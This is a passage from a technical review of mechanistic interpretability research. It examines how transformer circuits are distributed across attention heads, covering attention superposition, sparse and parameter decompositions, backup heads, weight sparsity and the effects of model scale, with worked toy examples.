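In split A, head 1 handles words and head 2 handles digits. In split B, both heads handle both. The two models give identical outputs on every text, but ablation affects them differently. Removing head 2 leaves the copying of words intact in split A, whereas in split B it halves the word signal and adds a false digit signal of the same size. A researcher would therefore report two separate circuits in the first model and one shared circuit in the second.

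If each head could carry two directions, the heads could divide the algorithm in even more ways. Head 1 could write the copied token at three times the required strength while head 2 subtracted it at twice the required strength. Removing head 1 would then make the model suppress the token it should copy.

The freedom disappears when the attention patterns differ. Moving D from one head to the other now changes the output by

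D · Σⱼ ( A₁(i, j) − A₂(i, j) ) · xⱼ

Suppose head 1 gives "lantern" 0.9 of its attention and "river" 0.1, while head 2 gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The output then changes by 0.3 · D · (x for "lantern" − x for "river"), which is zero only if D gives the same result for both words. The more the patterns differ, the more the division of work between the heads affects the output. The work can be divided in any way without changing the output only if the patterns match on every text. Matching on average isn't enough, because the formula applies to each text separately.

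Limited rank is another reason an algorithm may be spread over several heads. A head in GPT-2 small can carry at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so copying a token's entire vector would take twelve heads with the same attention pattern. Copying usually needs only enough of the vector to identify the token, but if the model needs more detail from one position than a single head can carry, several heads have to attend to that position.

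### Attention superposition

Heads with different attention patterns can also carry out one algorithm together. Suppose "maple" has appeared earlier in a text, and the model should predict "tree" after "the", "syrup" after "sweet" and "leaf" after "red". Each of these rules is a skip-trigram, which links an earlier token, the current token and the next one. A head's OV circuit reads only the earlier token, "maple", so the current word can change the strength of the head's output, through the attention weight, but not its direction.

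Two heads can still carry out all three rules. In this invented example, when each head attends fully to "maple", head 1 adds 2 to the logit of "tree" and 1.5 to the logit of "leaf", and head 2 adds 2 to the logit of "syrup" and 1.5 to the logit of "leaf".

| Current word | Head 1's attention to "maple" | Head 2's attention to "maple" | Logit of "tree" | Logit of "syrup" | Logit of "leaf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
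| the | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| sweet | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| red | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No head is dedicated to the rule for "leaf", and each head contributes to two rules. Removing head 1 would make the model predict "syrup" after "red". The attention superposition hypothesis describes this kind of arrangement.

Adam Jermyn and colleagues proposed the attention superposition hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a collection of preliminary notes by its interpretability team. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that they trained a toy model on skip-trigrams that shared an earlier token, so that no single head could tell the rules apart. The team later revised its account of the algorithm in a simpler, two-head version of the model. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that they concluded their example was not quite attention superposition.

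*An OV-Coherent Toy Model* gave another example and drew a similar objection. A commenter argued that a one-layer attention model is not a set of skip-trigrams, so there is no reason to expect the model to use them as its units. One author replied that they were much less impressed by the work in retrospect, largely for this reason, but still found some of the behaviour interesting.

The objection applies to the maple example too. We could say that head 1 raises "tree" and "leaf" after "the" or "red", and that head 2 raises "syrup" and "leaf" after "sweet" or "red". On that description, two heads carry out two simple operations and nothing is in superposition. To claim that there are really three units, we need some reason to think that the three rules are units in the model and not just in our description of it.

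*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) gives a cleaner example, with tasks that are separate by design. A three-head model learned two regression tasks by using every head for both, and reached the same solution as a four-head model.

Evidence from language models was harder to find. *Summing Up the Facts* studied how models recall facts. This seemed a promising place to look because a model probably stores many more kinds of facts than it has heads. Superposition would require the heads to have information about which relation the prompt is about, so that they could combine to extract the right fact. The models made too little use of that information for superposition to explain their recall. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes attention superposition as one of their team's priorities, but part of the motivation was still a toy model.

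### Replacing twelve heads with thousands

In 2025, researchers tried to extract the hypothetical units directly. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a substitute for each attention layer of Pythia 160M. The substitute has about 6,000 heads instead of 12, but only the 64 most active ones write at any position. Each new head, or unit, reads one direction and writes one direction:

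activation at i = Σⱼ A(i, j) · (w_read · xⱼ)

output at i = activation at i · w_write

Training adjusts the units so that their total output matches the original layer's. Researchers hope that each unit will perform a simple function, even if the original model divided that function among several heads.

To trace the units back to the original heads, He and colleagues estimated how much each head contributed to each unit's output. They then found the smallest number of heads that together supplied more than 90 per cent of it.

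| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | about a half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

By this count, about half of the units are spread over several heads. The paper's main text cites the same analysis but gives about 25 per cent. That figure might cover only units on exactly two heads, or only those on three or more.

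One unit performs induction for the word "you". It comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, although head 5.0 matters much more for induction overall. When the researchers patched each head, head 5.0 scored 4.00 and head 5.7 scored 0.62. Other units perform induction for last names, for abbreviations and in Italian text. This might suggest that the model has separate copying mechanisms for different sets of tokens.

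Units for particular words are not evidence of separate circuits, because the method would produce them even if the model had only one copying mechanism. A unit can write in only one direction, so it can't make "lantern" more likely in one text and "river" more likely in another. An ordinary head in Pythia 160M has 64 dimensions and can copy many different tokens, so the substitute layer has to represent it with many narrower units.

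The share of units spread over several heads is also hard to interpret, because it can include arbitrary divisions between heads along with any real superposition. If two original heads have the same attention pattern, the division between them may be as arbitrary as split B above. A unit for words would then come half from each head, even though the model needs only one pattern to compute it.

The units' attention patterns may also differ from the model's. Groups of 64 units share a QK circuit to save parameters, so they are not fully independent. When He and colleagues kept the original QK circuits fixed, the substitute left 12.4 per cent of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3 per cent when it learned new ones. The small improvement suggests that the new circuits differ from the originals. In early attempts, He and colleagues also found no units that fed into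 each other's queries or keys, as a previous-token head feeds an induction head, so they have not yet reconstructed a full induction circuit.

Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger comparison model, can spread one piece of information over several units. When the prompt is "36+62=", three units carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Each unit has a description that a person can understand, but none identifies the number alone.

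### Improving one head can make the model worse

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports possible signs of superposition in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Each input contained two pictures of handwritten characters with their labels, then a third picture to label. By the end of training, the model had memorised the label of each of 12,800 characters and used this knowledge to choose between the two labels in the input.

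All eight heads in the second layer attended to the correct label and copied it. Each gave the correct label about 80 per cent of its attention on average, but their attention could differ greatly on individual inputs. Singh and colleagues wondered why training had not pushed the heads closer to 100 per cent. They sharpened one head's attention by lowering the temperature of its softmax, which shifts weight towards the positions that already have the highest scores.

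Sharpening a second-layer head improved its performance when the other second-layer heads were switched off, but often made the whole model worse when all eight were on. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model stores its thousands of associations in superposition, because there is little room for them in eight heads of eight dimensions each. They call this suggestion somewhat speculative.

A simpler possible explanation is that the heads make different mistakes and the model adds up their attention weights, picking the label with the highest total. Suppose that on one input, head 1 gives the correct label 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6, while head 2 gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The correct label wins by 1.1 to 0.9. If sharpening head 1 changes its weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the wrong label wins by 1.1 to 0.9. Heads combined this way would therefore also do worse if one of them were sharpened too much.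 Under either explanation, we can't judge a head's contribution by how well it performs alone.

### Decomposing the weights instead of the heads

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took a different approach, which divides up the model's own weights instead of training a substitute layer. They applied it to a language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

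W = Σ_c u_c · v_cᵀ + remainder

Each piece, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent, reads one direction (v) and writes one direction (u). A layer's query matrix is a stack of its heads' query matrices, so one subcomponent can span several heads or lie mostly in one.

The method finds the pieces as follows:

- A second network estimates how important each piece is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1.
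- The method weakens the unimportant pieces by varying amounts. A piece with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, while a piece with importance 1 stays fully on.
- Some of these strengths are random. An optimiser chooses others to damage the output as much as possible.
- Training adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates so that the output stays close to the original. It also penalises having many important pieces at once and pieces that are important too often.

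The varied strengths matter because pieces can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a simpler test would miss both effects. Removing either one alone reveals its effect.

The decomposition produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were important at any position. Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at the attention heads in the second layer, numbered 1.0 to 1.5. None of the query or key pieces there lay entirely in one head, and most had some weight in all six.

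They describe this as only weak, indirect evidence that the computation is distributed, because a weight can be large and have no effect. Suppose a query piece writes (3, 4) in some head and a key piece writes (4, −3). Both vectors have length 5, but their dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the pair adds nothing to the head's attention scores. A pair that raises the scores also has no effect if it raises them equally at every position, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

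The pieces are not always spread evenly across heads. One query piece, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", has most of its weight in head 1.3, some in head 1.5 and very little elsewhere.

### Several heads that look at the previous token

Bushnaq and colleagues had stronger evidence than weight norms that previous-token attention is spread over several heads. Head 1.1 gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend there to some extent. One query piece and one key piece, both important at nearly every position, interact strongly at short distances in several of these heads.

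Removing one piece of the query matrix greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect on this attention. A single query piece therefore helps produce the same attention behaviour in several heads.

To test whether the heads all copy the same information, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. Both kinds of subspace overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less for reading and slightly more for writing. The heads seem to carry mostly different information from the same position, with a little duplication.

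One possible reason is that a single head can read only 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads can collect more about the previous token than one can. But the evidence that training arranged the heads to avoid duplication is weak. Their overlap is close to that of two random subspaces of this size, which is about a sixth on average before any weighting by the data. This is good evidence that the heads are not copies of each other, but six heads could in principle divide up all 768 dimensions with no overlap.

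### Shared work, copies and backups

If removing one head barely hurts performance, the computation may be split across several heads, duplicated in other heads, or performed by other heads only after the removal. In the invented models below, "lantern" becomes the top prediction only if it gains more than 3 points.

| How the heads relate | Head 1 adds | Head 2 adds | Total after removing head 1 | Total after removing head 2 |
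|---|---|---|---|---|
| They share the work | 4 | 4, using different information | 4 | 4 |
| They are copies | 4 | 4, using the same information | 4 | 4 |
| Head 2 is a backup | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Removing head 1 reduces the total from 8 to 4 in every model, and "lantern" remains the top prediction. Removing head 2 identifies the backup, because a backup head normally contributes nothing. Removing head 1 while holding head 2's output at its normal value also identifies it, because the total is still 4 in the first two models but falls to 0 in the model with a backup.

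Shared work and duplication are harder to tell apart because they give the same totals, but removing a head should lead to different mistakes. If two heads share the work, head 1 might carry the information that distinguishes "lantern" from "lamp", and head 2 the information that distinguishes "lantern" from "Lantern". Removing head 1 should then make the model confuse "lantern" with "lamp". If the heads are copies, removing one should not cause that confusion. Comparing the subspaces that the heads read from, as Bushnaq and colleagues did, addresses the same question without removing any heads.

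Backups cause the Hydra effect, a form of self-repair that researchers named in 2023. They found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. A backup that responds to damage has to come after the damaged part, because heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output. This helps explain a 2024 experiment in which removing the strongest induction head lowered a two-layer model's accuracy by only a point or two. The heads that made up for the loss were in the same layer, so they must have been writing useful information before the removal.

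Many models rescale the residual stream before the final output. If removing a head makes the total vector shorter, rescaling magnifies the remaining heads' contributions. This can look like a backup even when no other head has changed what it does.

When several heads share or duplicate the work of an algorithm, the algorithm is located in the whole group, and researchers have to remove all of those heads to show that they are needed. When a head has a backup, it may still carry out the whole algorithm in the intact model, even though removing it doesn't stop the behaviour.

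### Can the algorithm be localised in another unit?

An algorithm spread over several heads may still be compact when described in other units. If the heads have the same attention pattern, they act as one wider head, and the sum of their OV matrices is a better unit than any one of them. Similarly, several heads take part in the previous-token case, but much of their attention to recent tokens requires one query piece.

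That query piece also interacts with another key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Removing the query piece would disrupt both this behaviour and previous-token attention.

The information that the heads carry is spread over more pieces of the weights than the mechanism that directs their attention. The value matrix in the same layer has 226 active pieces, many of which respond to particular kinds of tokens. For example, one responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another to words and numbers related to time, such as "December" and "2002". This suggests that nearly all tokens share the pieces that determine where to attend, while different pieces carry their content. Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace induction in this model, so we don't know whether the matching of repeated words and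 repeated digits divides in the same way.

Even with these smaller units, the size of a circuit depends on the test. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. With only six units on, this rises to 0.895. But when an optimiser tries to lower it by choosing how strongly to turn on the other units, the probability falls below 0.0005. A larger circuit of 150 units still gives "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same kind of attack. The six units can produce the answer, but they leave out many others that normally suppress competing predictions.

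A more basic objection to localising algorithms in learned units is that any algorithm can be localised, given enough freedom to define the units. Someone could find a change to the weights that stops a model from copying, call that change a unit, and conclude that copying takes place in one unit. Such a result is informative only if the method finds its units without targeting a particular behaviour, and the units can then be used to predict the results of new experiments.

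The parameter decomposition partly meets this standard. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on general text, not on examples of previous-token attention, and the query piece affected attention as they expected. The number of active pieces was also stable, staying between 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied the room available by a factor of eight. In the comparison methods, which train substitutes for MLP blocks, the number of active units grew roughly in line with the room available.

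They also found a piece in an MLP block that was active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but little or not at all on colons elsewhere. They then edited the model by hand so that this piece's output strongly favoured the letter "o", which made the model much more likely to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

This edit's success is encouraging but limited. A conventional small weight update, trained on 947 examples, achieved the same goal with fewer side effects. An update trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text, but not on text elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the task because the model seemed to have parts devoted to emoticons. The edit also changed an MLP block, so it does not test the units they found in attention.

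Several other results suggest that the pieces are an imperfect description of the model. Some pieces seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input is positive or negative. Keeping only the pieces with an estimated importance above 0.1 raises the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.95, about the level the original model reached after 11 per cent of its training. The importance estimates also fail under stronger attacks. When an optimiser had 20 steps to find a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, but with 160 steps it was 25.3.

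The objection is more serious for low-rank sparse attention, because its units don't have to correspond to anything in the original weights and can write in only one direction. A stronger test would apply both methods to the same model and compare their predictions about which tokens a given change to the weights should affect. So far, He et al. and Bushnaq et al. have studied different models, so their results don't show whether the two methods would find the same units.

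## What makes circuits sparser or more distributed?

The same algorithm can run in two attention heads in one model and in a dozen in another. Possible causes include the number of heads, the number of tasks, penalties on the weights, random initialisation, the length of training and the size of the model. Researchers have varied some of these while holding the rest fixed, mostly in very small models. They have studied the others only by comparing existing models, which usually differ in several ways.

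### The number of heads and tasks

The clearest controlled evidence comes from *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, which trains a one-layer attention-only model with one to four heads on two tasks. Each prompt contains 40 examples that pair six numbers with two answers, followed by six new numbers for which the model has to predict both answers. The first answer is a weighted sum of inputs 1 to 4 and the second is a weighted sum of inputs 3 to 6, with some noise. The weights change with every prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples. Each answer always uses the same inputs, so the model can learn which ones during training.

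Each head compares the new inputs with those of every example and averages the examples' answers. Some heads give more weight to similar examples, and others to dissimilar ones. When this preference is weak, their outputs are roughly

head favouring similar examples ≈ ȳ + ωc

head favouring dissimilar examples ≈ ȳ − ωc

where ȳ is the plain average of the answers, ω is the strength of the preference, and c measures how much the answers rise with similarity. Only c helps with the prediction. The OV circuits multiply the first output by μ and the second by −μ, so the total is 2μωc and the average cancels out. In models trained on a single task, ω was about 0.13 and μ about 3.5, which makes 2μω about 0.9. The result is close to one step of gradient descent, a standard way of fitting a line to data. A single head can't cancel the average, and it predicted less accurately.

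One task therefore needs two heads. With two tasks, training produced a different arrangement for each number of heads:

| Heads | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | One head serves both tasks |
| 2 | One pair serves both tasks |
| 3 | All three heads serve both tasks, in different proportions |
| 4 | Each task has its own pair |

The paper describes these as the ranges H = 1, H = 2, 2 < H < 2N and H ≥ 2N, where N is the number of tasks and H is the number of heads. It tests only N = 2, so the evidence for each range comes from that one case.

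With one or two heads, both answers depend on all six inputs, including two that are irrelevant to each. Three heads can remove the irrelevant inputs by making their effects cancel. These invented numbers show how:

| Head | Weight on inputs 1–2 | Weight on inputs 3–4 | Weight on inputs 5–6 | Weight on answer 1 | Weight on answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
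| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

An input's effect on an answer is the product of the two weights in each row, summed over the rows. For inputs 5 and 6 and answer 1, this gives (−1 × −1) + (0 × 2) + (1 × −1) = 0, as it should. The effects are 3, 3, 0 for answer 1 and 0, 3, 3 for answer 2. The weights on each answer also sum to zero, so the plain average still cancels. The trained model's third head likewise had a negative weight on one answer and a positive weight on the other.

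Removing head 3 changes the effects on answer 1 to 2, 3 and 1, and the effects on answer 2 to 1, 3 and 2, so performance drops on both tasks. In the four-head model, removing one of the first task's heads does not affect the second task. A circuit search would therefore find one shared circuit in the three-head model and two separate circuits in the four-head model.

Sparsity depends on more than the number of heads. The paper contrasts its results with an earlier analysis in which each head handled one task. The models in that analysis had as many heads as tasks, the tasks used separate inputs, and training began from specially chosen weights. Extra heads can also go almost unused. When the model had three or four heads for a single task, some runs left one head with weights close to zero.

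A language model performs far more tasks than it has heads, so if the same ranges applied, it would be normal for a head to serve several tasks. But language models have no fixed list of separate tasks, and even in the three-head regression model the arrangement varied between runs.

### Penalties on the weights

Training often includes an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the prediction error. A head's QK and OV circuits are each a product of two matrices, and penalising the two matrices has a different effect from penalising their product.

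Suppose the product is a single number, w = a · b. Since (|a| − |b|)² can't be negative, a² + b² is at least 2|w|, with equality when |a| = |b|. For w = 12, a² + b² is 145 for the factors 1 and 12, 25 for 3 and 4, and 24 for two factors of √12. A penalty on a² + b², minimised over all factors with the same product, is therefore a penalty on |w|.

The same argument works for matrices. Any matrix W is a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. The strengths of these pieces, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, are its singular values, and their sum is its nuclear norm. Let U and V hold the directions of the pieces. If W = A · B, then

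σ₁ + σ₂ + … = trace(Uᵀ · A · B · V) ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

where ‖A‖² is the sum of A's squared entries. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second is the one for single numbers. Both become equalities when A and B each carry the square root of every piece's strength. The smallest possible L2 penalty on the factors is therefore twice the nuclear norm of their product.

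The nuclear norm penalises a matrix for using many directions. A matrix with one singular value of 2 and a matrix with four singular values of 1 have the same sum of squares, 4, but the first has a nuclear norm of 2 and the second has a nuclear norm of 4. An L2 penalty on the factors therefore favours using a few strong directions in each head over many weak ones.

Jermyn and colleagues used this relation to design a penalty for a substitute attention layer with many heads. They wanted it to separate independent skip-trigrams but keep induction in one head. For each head, the penalty is

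(nuclear norm of W_QK × nuclear norm of W_OV)^β, with β between ½ and 1

To see why this range works, suppose that each skip-trigram requires one direction of strength 1 in both circuits. Two skip-trigrams in separate heads have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If they share a head, the norm of each circuit is 2, so the penalty is 4^β, which exceeds 2 whenever β is above ½.

Suppose induction needs ten directions for matching tokens and ten for copying them. If one head does both, the penalty is 100^β, or about 32 for β = 0.75. If ten heads each copy along one direction, every head still needs all ten matching directions, because any token might precede the one to be copied. The total penalty is then 10 × 10^β, or about 56. One head has a lower penalty than ten whenever β is below 1.

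An ordinary L2 penalty adds the two norms instead of multiplying them. Up to a constant factor, the penalty for two skip-trigrams is then 4 whether they share a head or not, while the penalty for induction is 20 in one head and 110 in ten. Ordinary L2 should therefore favour merging heads that attend to the same places, but it should not favour separating unrelated skip-trigrams. Training may still stop at a solution that doesn't have the lowest penalty, and the limit on how many directions a head can carry may also force a split across heads.

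Some heads in the substitute layer implemented skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but Jermyn and colleagues could not get the layer to train well. They then tried a simpler method, training 100,000 units on one layer of an 18-layer transformer. Each unit could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each unit to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. This is evidence for attention superposition in a model trained on text, although the notes describe it as preliminary.

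The results also complicate the distinction between narrow skip-trigram heads and wide induction heads. Jermyn and colleagues grouped units that used the same combination of heads, since such units attend to the same places and differ only in what they copy. The group sizes varied smoothly, whereas they had expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. A penalty designed around two types of head may therefore divide a real model incorrectly.

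### Forcing most weights to zero

An L2 penalty can leave every weight small but nonzero. Training a model with most of its weights fixed at zero imposes much stronger sparsity. Each component can then read from only a few others, so fewer connections can share a computation.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares a sparse and a dense model with similar prediction error on their training text. On simple tasks, the smallest circuits in the sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in the dense model. Removing the few nodes in the sparse model's circuits severely damaged performance, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Adding edges could make them more accurate.

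This is strong evidence that sparse weights produce smaller circuits, because the researchers imposed the sparsity themselves. But the comparison matches models on prediction error, so the 16-fold figure doesn't account for any extra size or training time a sparse model needs to reach the same error as a dense one. Circuit size is also measured in connections between small units, so the result doesn't imply that the algorithms use 16 times fewer attention heads.

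*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of single weights in a sparse model trained on code, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia 70M as a dense comparison. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed the paper's checks, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

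It is less clear whether a sparse model explains how an ordinary dense one works. A small circuit in a sparse model proves that the task doesn't require a large circuit, but the dense model might use a different algorithm. Muşat's models used different circuits for the same task even though they had the same architecture, so a sparse model and a dense one could easily differ too.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* tries to link a sparse model to a dense one with bridges, linear maps between their residual streams. The researchers start with an existing dense model and train the sparse model and the bridges together. A combined model that uses some layers from each still predicts text well.

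With a bridge, researchers can change one node in the sparse model, translate the change into the dense model, and see whether the output moves as the sparse circuit predicts. If it does, the dense model probably represents the same information in a usable form. But the dense model could still compute that information through thousands of small contributions where the sparse model uses a few connections. Bridges can therefore more easily support the claim that two models share an algorithm than the claim that their circuits are equally small.

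Attention patterns can also be sparse, meaning that a head reads from few positions, whereas sparse weights limit how many dimensions it uses. A head could attend to a single word and still copy information along all 64 of its dimensions, so one kind of sparsity doesn't guarantee the other. Jermyn and colleagues also penalised broad attention in some versions of their substitute layer, but the results were too messy to isolate the penalty's effect.

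### Why spare heads join in

A model without imposed sparsity often uses several heads for an algorithm that one head could perform. For example, in the model that Singh and colleagues studied in 2024, several induction heads in one layer contributed to the same answer.

A simplified calculation shows how such additive heads can form. Suppose the answer depends only on the sum of two heads' contributions, and each contribution is the product of two equal weights. Gradient descent then changes each contribution in proportion to its current size. If the contributions start at 0.01 and 0.02 and the task needs a total of 3, they grow at the same relative rate and end at 1 and 2. Both heads learn the task because increasing either contribution reduces the error until the total reaches 3. Their relative sizes stay the same throughout, so the random starting weights determine each head's share.

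The single-task models in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* behaved similarly. Whether a model had two, three or four heads, the heads that favoured similar examples had a combined output strength of about 3.5 after training, though the number of heads contributing to that total could vary.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports a case with larger numbers. A model with 51 million parameters and 128 heads learned to retrieve a codeword that had appeared earlier in a children's story. To find the relevant heads, the paper tracks how varied each head's output is across prompts. A head that always attends to the same place produces nearly the same output every time, while one that looks for the codeword produces a different output for each word. Four heads in the first layer became much more varied as the model learned the task, and they attended strongly to the codeword. Removing them had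 these effects:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 0.3 | 83.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.7% |
| 0.14 | 77.2% |
| 0.15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7% |

Removing the four heads one at a time causes losses that add up to 36.6 percentage points, but removing all four together causes a loss of 69.2 points. The heads therefore partly compensate for one another. Heads whose contributions add together would produce this pattern, because an answer can stay correct without one contribution but not without all four.

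The paper repeated the training from six random starting points and identified four heads in two of the models, five in three and six in one. In the first model, all the identified heads were in the first layer, and in the other five they were in the last three of the eight layers. The starting point evidently has a large effect on where the circuit forms. It seems to affect the number of heads less, although this number also depends on how sharp a change in output the researcher requires to count a head.

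One of the later-layer models may spread retrieval over early and late layers. Removing its four late heads lowered accuracy from 52.6 to 27.3 per cent, and removing the four first-layer heads with the same numbers as those that mattered in the other model lowered it to 25.1 per cent. The paper concludes that it does, but the random control removed only late heads. Removing any four first-layer heads might have damaged the input to the late ones. Head numbers also do not correspond across models with different random starts, so there is no obvious reason why the same four should matter in both.

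### Heads change roles during training

The heads in a circuit can change even after a model has learned the task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They studied four tasks: indirect object identification, greater-than comparisons of years, subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

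In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the model's main successor head, lost that role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 was taking it on. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same.

To see whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the name task into three steps and measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected type of head. For example, they measured how much of the effect of all earlier heads on the name-copying heads came from the inhibition heads. These shares were generally above 50 per cent and stayed stable once the circuit had formed. They chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint by what they did then, so the result supports a stable algorithm whose steps move between heads.

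A list of the heads in a circuit can become outdated during training while the description of the circuit's algorithm remains accurate. The list changed less between checkpoints in the larger models, but the circuits for choosing "he" or "she" could still change considerably late in training.

Further training doesn't always move a circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* examines a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters whose training data was switched from one dataset to another after 17,600 steps. The same five heads met the paper's threshold for induction before the switch and 8,000 steps after it. Both datasets are English web text and the second phase was short, so this is a mild test.

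None of these results shows that longer training consistently makes circuits smaller or larger. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size could stay stable or fluctuate considerably during training, with no clear pattern by model or task.

### Do larger models use more heads?

Tigges and colleagues also compared circuit sizes across models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, averaging the number of components over all checkpoints. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for greater-than comparisons, 0.72 for names and for subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns.

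Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because Pythia has only six model sizes in this range. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and only the greater-than result does. Larger models also have more components, from 48 attention heads in the smallest to 1,024 in the largest, so a circuit can contain more heads but make up a smaller share of the model.

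Models with more parameters don't always have more heads. Pythia 410M has 384 heads, while the larger Pythia 1B has 128. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found had about four times as many edges in Pythia 410M as in Pythia 1B, so in this case circuit size followed the number of heads more closely than the number of parameters.

Evidence on induction is similarly mixed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* argues that induction spreads over more heads at larger scale, mainly because it found 11 induction heads in Pythia 410M and at most six in the 124-million-parameter model. It selects heads by how strongly they attend to the token that induction should copy, then removes them as a group. The results for three Pythia models don't show a steady rise:

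| Model | Attention heads | Accuracy on induction | Induction heads removed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 4.7% | 2 | 0.05% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 3.7% | 3 | 0.85% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 3.7% | 8 | 0.10% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 3.7% | 11 | 0% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 4.05% | 3 | 0.25% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 4.05% | 6 | 0.05% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 4.05% | 11 | 0% |

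Three heads account for more of the effect in Pythia 1B than in the smaller Pythia 410M. The paper concludes that induction circuits contain three to 11 heads across its models and don't grow in proportion to the total number of heads.

All these figures are fragile because accuracy is below 5 per cent. With 2,000 test sequences, the difference between removing eight and 11 heads in Pythia 410M is two correct answers. The random controls also varied widely. In Pythia 1B, nine random groups of heads, matched to the 11 induction heads, were each removed in turn, and accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 36 per cent. The highest result was nine times the model's accuracy with no heads removed. Some heads must normally interfere with the model's answers on this artificial task, so its starting accuracy is a poor measure of how much induction it can do.

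The paper also argues that individual heads become less specialised at larger scale. It reports that the strongest induction head attends to the right token 681 times as much as a baseline in the 124-million-parameter model and 203 times as much in Pythia 410M. The paper defines the baseline as attention spread evenly over the text, but on its 256-token sequences no head could attend to a token more than about 255 times as much as that. The 681 figure must therefore use some other baseline, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The two models were also trained on different text.

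### Model families that behave alike

Models of similar size can also differ in how many heads they use for the same task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* compares Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses only about a billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Removing two heads in OLMo 1B, four in OLMoE or six in Pythia 1B had nearly the full effect on induction. These models differ in architecture, training text and number of heads, and OLMo 1B was right on only 1 per cent of the test sequences before any heads were removed.

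In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six comparison models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" They chose a task that all their models could do, and every model was at least 98 per cent accurate. They then swapped the two numbers and measured how far restoring each head at the final position moved the answer back towards the original.

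They conclude that the four Qwen models rely on one or two heads, while Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B spread the task over many. Their published scores support this only in part. The last column, calculated from those scores, gives the two strongest heads' share of the total for the top ten:

| Model | Strongest head | Second head | Share of the top ten's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 66% |
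| Qwen3 4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 47% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 33% |
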